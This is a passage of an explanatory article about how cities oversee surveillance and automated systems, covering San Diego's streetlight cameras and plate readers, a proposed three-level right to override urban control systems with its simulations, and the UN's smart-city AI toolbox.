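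The data can also reach other agencies. A plate-reader network stores the time and location of each car it detects, and anyone with access to the database can search those records later. One wrong sharing setting can open them to agencies that the council's privacy policy was meant to exclude.

### San Diego's streetlights

Streetlights with sensors have worried people in San Diego, California. In 2016 the city agreed to spend about $30 million on them, hoping to build the world's largest smart-city platform, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper history reposted by the campaign group PANA. Cities Today reports that the city began installing 3,200 of the lights in 2017 to save energy and improve parking and traffic management. The lights could also record video and sound. Police discovered the video function nearly two years after the purchase, according to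 Vice's *Streetlight spy cameras have led to a massive privacy backlash*, and the city did not tell the public about the devices until 2019.

San Diego police began requesting footage from the city's streetlight cameras in 2018 and used it hundreds of times, including in more than 30 homicide investigations. NBC San Diego's *San Diego City Council approves changes to surveillance technology ordinance* reports that during the 2020 protests over the murder of George Floyd, police used the streetlights nearly 40 times in five days to investigate protesters for vandalism and looting. In September 2020 the mayor ordered the sensors and cameras turned off until the city had rules for them.

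Tech Policy Press' *San Diego street smarts and surveillance* argues that the supplier's contract made police use likely from the start, but that no watchdog existed to point this out. A careful reader of the contract might therefore have raised the problem before the city installed any cameras.

In August 2022 the council passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance. KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024) describes the procedure:

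1. Each department lists its surveillance technology.
2. It publishes a report on the use and impact of each item.
3. It holds community meetings.
4. The Privacy Advisory Board, a volunteer panel of experts and residents, makes a recommendation.
5. The council votes on whether the department may use the technology.

Police then proposed a new network of cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights. In June 2023 the board unanimously advised the council to reject it, citing missing information about suppliers and weak protection against unauthorised access. The council approved the network in August. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Smart Streetlights Update* (2024) records that the board then criticised the planned contract for not prohibiting suppliers from sharing data. In July 2024 police used the ordinance's exception for "exigent circumstances" to deploy cameras at 14 locations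 before the city's Pride festival.

The council had meanwhile narrowed the ordinance in January 2024, exempting police databases and fixed security cameras, among other things, from review. Mayor Todd Gloria had argued that the law was too broad and hampered city operations.

San Diego's smart streetlight programme began with traffic planning but is now used for police investigations instead. According to the San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy Smart Streetlight Camera* (2025), the cameras do not collect pedestrian or bicycle counts, or data on vehicle movements.

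### The dispute over Flock

San Diego's plate readers came from Flock Safety, a company with 80,000 cameras in 6,000 communities. Flock was a subcontractor of Ubicquia, which held the city's contract.

For months in 2025, federal and out-of-state agencies could search San Diego's license plate database, which California law does not allow. Police Chief Scott Wahl called this "an honest miss" and said that nobody had used the database for immigration cases, according to KPBS's *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (2026). The police changed the settings and began auditing searches regularly. In October 2025, California's attorney general sued the nearby city of El Cajon, whose police had continued to share data out of state despite warnings.

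The same month, the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights reported that the US Border Patrol had back-door access to the networks of at least 10 police departments in Washington state. Flock told Abramsky that its system has no back door, that it has never worked with ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, and that customers own and control all their data. Some police analysts suspect that individual officers illegally passed on information. Even if Flock is right, its customers still have to choose the correct settings, and San Diego's settings were wrong for months.

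In June 2026 opponents tried to remove the contract's $2 million from the city budget, but a council majority kept it. Two men sued in August, alleging that police had wrongly arrested them because of the plate readers. In September the American Civil Liberties Union's local foundation asked a court to stop the programme. Councilman Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the cameras, withdrew his support in October. He still believed the police used them responsibly, but said residents feared the cameras were helping the federal immigration crackdown, according to KPBS's *Councilman Whitburn calls for removal of Flock cameras after repeated support* (2026).

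In November a local reporter revealed that police had used the plate readers to investigate one of their own officers. They had tracked his car and the car of a domestic violence victim they suspected he was in a relationship with. She was not suspected of any crime. The department confirmed that it had used plate data in at least six internal investigations and said this was not misuse. The council had not known that police could track people this way.

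Five of the nine council members could withdraw permission for the cameras, but the mayor could veto their decision unless a sixth member joined them. Another supporter, Raul Campillo, changed sides after the revelation. Mayor Gloria then promised not to use the veto, saying that "safeguards alone are not enough" (KPBS, *Mayor Gloria says he won't veto if council cancels Flock contract Monday*, 2026).

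On 16 November the council voted to withdraw permission for the plate readers (7–0) and the streetlight cameras (5–2). It renewed permission for dozens of other police technologies. The votes were part of the yearly review the ordinance requires, so opponents did not have to wait for the contract to expire. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reports that the equipment will stay up until the city and Flock agree on its removal.

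The decision applies to plate readers from any supplier. Reno, Nevada, cancelled its Flock contract and immediately switched to Axon, which sells essentially the same technology, according to a reporter in KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*. Changing suppliers may fix a data-sharing problem, but a city still has to decide whether police should record every passing car.

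San José kept its 474 Flock cameras and tightened the rules in 2026. It cut data storage from a year to 30 days and banned cameras outside places of worship, consulates and some clinics. Outside agencies must state the type of crime and a case number before searching the data, according to CBS News' *San Jose police changes its automated license plate reader policy*. Mountain View, Los Altos Hills and Santa Cruz ended their contracts, while Oakland extended its own in 2025. San José's rules are an improvement, but San Diego already had a 30-day limit and weekly audits. Limits on outside agencies would not have stopped San Diego police from searching their own database.

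### A right to override

San Diego's council could withdraw a police tool at a scheduled meeting. Residents facing a badly timed traffic signal or an unfair plan for power cuts may need a faster procedure. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a three-level procedure for electricity supply, public buildings and traffic signals.

| Level | Who can act | Grounds | Longest duration |
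|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | Engineers on duty | An immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| Municipal pause | A designated city official | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service quality passes its threshold | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | A standing board that includes community representatives | The effects are serious, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

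Any resident can request an override, but only the official or the board can order the two longer overrides. Each override requires a public notice and a later report, and a board hold also requires a plan to fix the problem. An operator may stop a system before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. The proposal does not specify whether the board can renew a hold after 30 days.

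The main measure of fairness is a disparity ratio:

disparity ratio = (harm to the group / the group's baseline) / (harm to everyone else / their baseline)

For power cuts, the harm is the electricity people did not get, and the baseline is what they would have used. If customers with medical needs lose 6 per cent of their electricity and everyone else loses 4 per cent, the ratio is 1.5, which is above the suggested threshold of 1.2 and would trigger an override. Other suggested triggers include 30 minutes of lost accessibility within 24 hours, for example because a lift is out of service. Mushkani intends each city to set its own thresholds after public discussion.

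An override may only switch the system to a fallback that engineers have already tested, which is a safe state as described earlier. For electricity, the fallback rotates power cuts between areas, limits the disparity between them and exempts clinics and lifts. Occupied buildings stay between 20 and 24°C. Traffic signals return to a fixed plan with a walk phase in every cycle and priority for buses on certain routes.

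Before launch, the city would work through scenarios with community groups and rehearse overrides. It would also run the software in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions but can't carry them out. City officials would then decide whether to switch the software on, and publish their reasons.

The period over which a city measures disparity strongly affects whether the disparity passes a threshold. If a utility cuts off one district for an hour and then the next, the first district's ratio will pass any threshold during that hour, even if both have lost the same amount by evening.

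Mushkani's proof that the fallback limits disparity has the opposite problem. It assumes that if the ratio stays below 1.2 at every moment, it will also do so over the whole period. This is true if both groups' demand rises and falls together, but not in general. Suppose customers with medical needs use 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) in the afternoon and 30 in the evening, while everyone else uses 90 and then 30. If everyone's supply is cut by 20 per cent in the evening, the ratio at that time is 1. But each group loses 6 MWh, which is 15 per cent of the first group's use for the day and 5 per cent of the other's, so the ratio for the day is 3. A city would therefore need to monitor the cumulative ratio as well as the current one.

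### What the simulations show

Mushkani tested the idea in three computer simulations. One covered a day of power shortages, another a grid of 16 junctions, and the third a community centre where the heating went down at 8 p.m. although older visitors stayed until 10.

| Measure | Without override | With override |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity ratio in power cuts | 5.61 | 0.69 |
| Total electricity cut | 76.51 MWh | 76.51 MWh |
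| Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 seconds | 55.9 seconds |
| Average vehicle delay | 48.2 seconds | 54.2 seconds |
| Average deviation from planned gaps between buses | 1.59 minutes | 0.87 minutes |
| Hours of discomfort for older visitors | 2 | 0 |
| Energy used by the building | 6,920.5 kWh | 6,997.5 kWh |

The power result looks dramatic partly because Mushkani gave the original controller a cost formula that disadvantaged customers with medical or accessibility needs. Any fallback that treated them equally would have greatly reduced the disparity. The simulation shows that a fallback can correct an unfair controller, but it doesn't measure how unfair real controllers are.

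The override also reversed the imbalance, since a ratio of 0.69 means that other customers lost about 1.45 times as much as the protected group, relative to demand. The published figures imply that the protected customers used about a quarter of the electricity, so an equal share of the cuts would have been about 19 MWh. They lost 49.7 MWh without the override and 14.2 MWh with it, while everyone else's loss rose from 26.8 to 62.3 MWh. If the other customers could use the same threshold of 1.2, they could demand an override of their own.

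People who depend on medical equipment can die if they lose power, which is a good reason to favour them. But the city should say openly that it is choosing to give them priority. The ratio measures lost electricity, so an hour without a ventilator counts the same as an hour without a television that uses the same power.

The traffic result is easier to defend. Pedestrians waited 48.2 seconds less on average, while vehicles lost 6 seconds. If each vehicle carries one person, the change saves time overall when there is at least one pedestrian for every eight vehicles. A city might accept the change with fewer pedestrians if many of them are elderly and tempted to cross on red.

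At the community centre, the override used only 1.1 per cent more energy. Staff could have achieved the same result by correcting the heating timetable, so an override would matter most when the timetable is wrong on a particular evening or when nobody in the building has access to the settings.

All the data are synthetic, and no city has tried the method. City staff and community organisations helped choose the measures and rehearse the procedure, but they supplied no operating records and did not endorse the thresholds. The paper's algorithm applies the fallback as soon as a measure passes its threshold, so the simulations test the fallbacks but not whether a civic board would meet in time or decide well.

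### Powers that cities already have

Cities don't have to wait for a new right to override, because they can already use several other powers.

| Power | What it can do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval vote before purchase | Refuse a system or attach conditions | The council lacks information or ignores its advisers |
| Contract terms | Control updates, data sharing and the cost of leaving | Nobody checks whether the supplier complies |
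| Public register | Tell residents what the city uses and who is responsible | Residents learn about a system but cannot stop it |
| Audits | Find errors and improper use | The rules that auditors apply are too loose |
| Independent board | Examine a system without running it | The board can only advise |
| Cancellation | End a use that the city no longer accepts | The city has no fallback or switches to a similar product |

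San Diego's board identified the risk of unauthorised access two years before outside agencies searched the database, but it could not block the purchase. The weekly audits can catch officers who break the rules, but they did not prevent the dispute over internal investigations, because the department considered those searches legitimate. Someone other than the auditor has to decide whether the rules are acceptable.

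The yearly vote has had the clearest effect, since it withdrew permission for two technologies. It is too early to know how this will affect crime or wrongful arrests. Only an unusual scandal persuaded the sixth council member, so the power to cancel doesn't guarantee that a city will act on less visible problems.

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, software that selected welfare applications for fraud investigation, before its use became routine. Early tests revealed bias, so officials adjusted the training data. In a pilot from June to August 2023, the software wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and people of other nationalities. The city ended the project that November, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026). Officials had measured the errors in real use, and stopping a pilot is much easier than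 replacing a system that a whole department depends on.

Helsinki publishes a register of its AI systems, their purposes and the officials who oversee them. Entries include a parking chatbot and a library assistant. A register helps residents direct a complaint to the right person, but there is no evidence yet that the Helsinki register has changed a decision. It would be more useful if it also listed high-stakes systems, along with each system's fallback, the date of the last test and the person who can order a pause.

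A city could use its contract with a supplier to require the city's consent before the supplier adds a function, prohibit data sharing by default, and settle in advance who removes the equipment and deletes the data after a pause. A former police chief interviewed in *Cities have power over surveillance technology* (Lawrence, 2026) advises cities to start by tracing the funding. Control of the budget is a real power, but San Diego's failed attempt to use it in June also became an argument about libraries, which were competing for the same funds. A separate vote on permission let the council consider the cameras on their own.

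### What the United Nations asks of cities

On 4 November 2026 a UN initiative called United for Smart Sustainable Cities launched a toolbox for cities that use AI. Its main report offers an eight-step implementation cycle, safeguards that depend on risk, measurement tools and practical templates, according to ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, which led the work with UN-Habitat. The UN's announcement, PR Newswire's *New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities* (2026), lists four core rules:

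- start from the city's problem, not from the technology
- keep public decisions under meaningful human control
- apply stronger safeguards where the possible effects are greater
- accept that deciding not to use AI can be a responsible outcome

The last rule matters because a city that has paid for a pilot may see cancellation as a failure. Cities using the toolbox are also meant to consider who could be harmed, who is accountable and when they should change course or stop.

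According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the toolbox recommends human rights impact assessments, independent reviews and mandatory consultation with the people affected for high-impact uses, such as running critical infrastructure. This goes further than the EU's AI Act, which exempts critical infrastructure from its duty to assess effects on people's rights. In the earlier burst water main example, an assessment could have identified the resident on dialysis before the software lowered the pressure.

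However, the toolbox is only guidance, so a resident can't use it to force a pause. Málaga, Dubai and Baghdad are the first pilot cities, and the UN invites others to join them in testing it in 2027, according to U4SSC's *Working Group 8 on Guiding Principles and Frameworks*. Only 36 per cent of cities have adopted ethical guidelines for AI, according to UN-Habitat's *International guidelines on people centred smart cities* (2025).

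### Objections to giving cities and residents these powers

**Reviews can take too long.** San Diego originally gave its departments one year to get all their existing surveillance technology approved or stop using it. The departments identified about 300 items, so the council would have had to approve nearly six a week. After a year it had approved none, and it postponed the deadline to September 2026 because members feared disrupting essential services, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council extends deadline for approval of city's surveillance technology* (2023). A city could avoid this delay by reviewing high-stakes systems first and exempting ordinary office software. San Diego did exempt office software, but it also exempted police databases, which deserved a closer look.

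**Residents may lack technical expertise.** Under Mushkani's proposal, engineers would test the fallback beforehand, and a volunteer board would decide only whether the harm justified using it. The board would still need reliable measurements and someone independent to explain them. San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board complained in a draft memo, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, that the police had not supplied critical information that the ordinance required. Under Green's proposal to put the burden of proof on the agency, missing information would be enough reason to refuse.

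**Vocal groups may dominate these decisions.** UN-Habitat reports that only 20 per cent of residents actively take part in smart-city initiatives. Nearly everyone who spoke at San Diego's November meeting opposed the plate readers, but several hours of comments can't show what 1.4 million residents think. Leaving decisions to officials would not solve this, because police unions and suppliers are organised groups too. A city could choose some board members by lot and require the board to cite published measurements. Thresholds make arbitrary pauses harder, though organised groups can also try to influence which groups the city measures and where it sets the thresholds.

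Measuring fairness also reduces residents' privacy. To calculate the disparity in power cuts, a utility needs to know which homes have medical equipment. It could keep this information separate from its other data and publish only totals, but a small district's total might still identify someone.

**A mistaken pause can cause harm.** San Diego's police say the plate readers helped solve 941 cases in nearly three years, or roughly 27 a month. If that is right, a 30-day pause could affect about that many investigations. Police might have solved some of the cases without the cameras, but no published comparison shows how many. Cities also have to weigh the figure against wrongful arrests and the tracking of people who are not suspects.

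The effect of a pause is easier to estimate for a traffic signal. If 10,000 vehicles a day each lost 6 seconds, a 30-day pause would delay drivers by about 500 hours in total, which the city could tolerate while it investigated a dangerous crossing. On a power grid, a pause at the wrong moment could black out a whole region. Automatic load shedding should therefore stay on while a civic board reviews which districts lose power first and changes the order before the next emergency.
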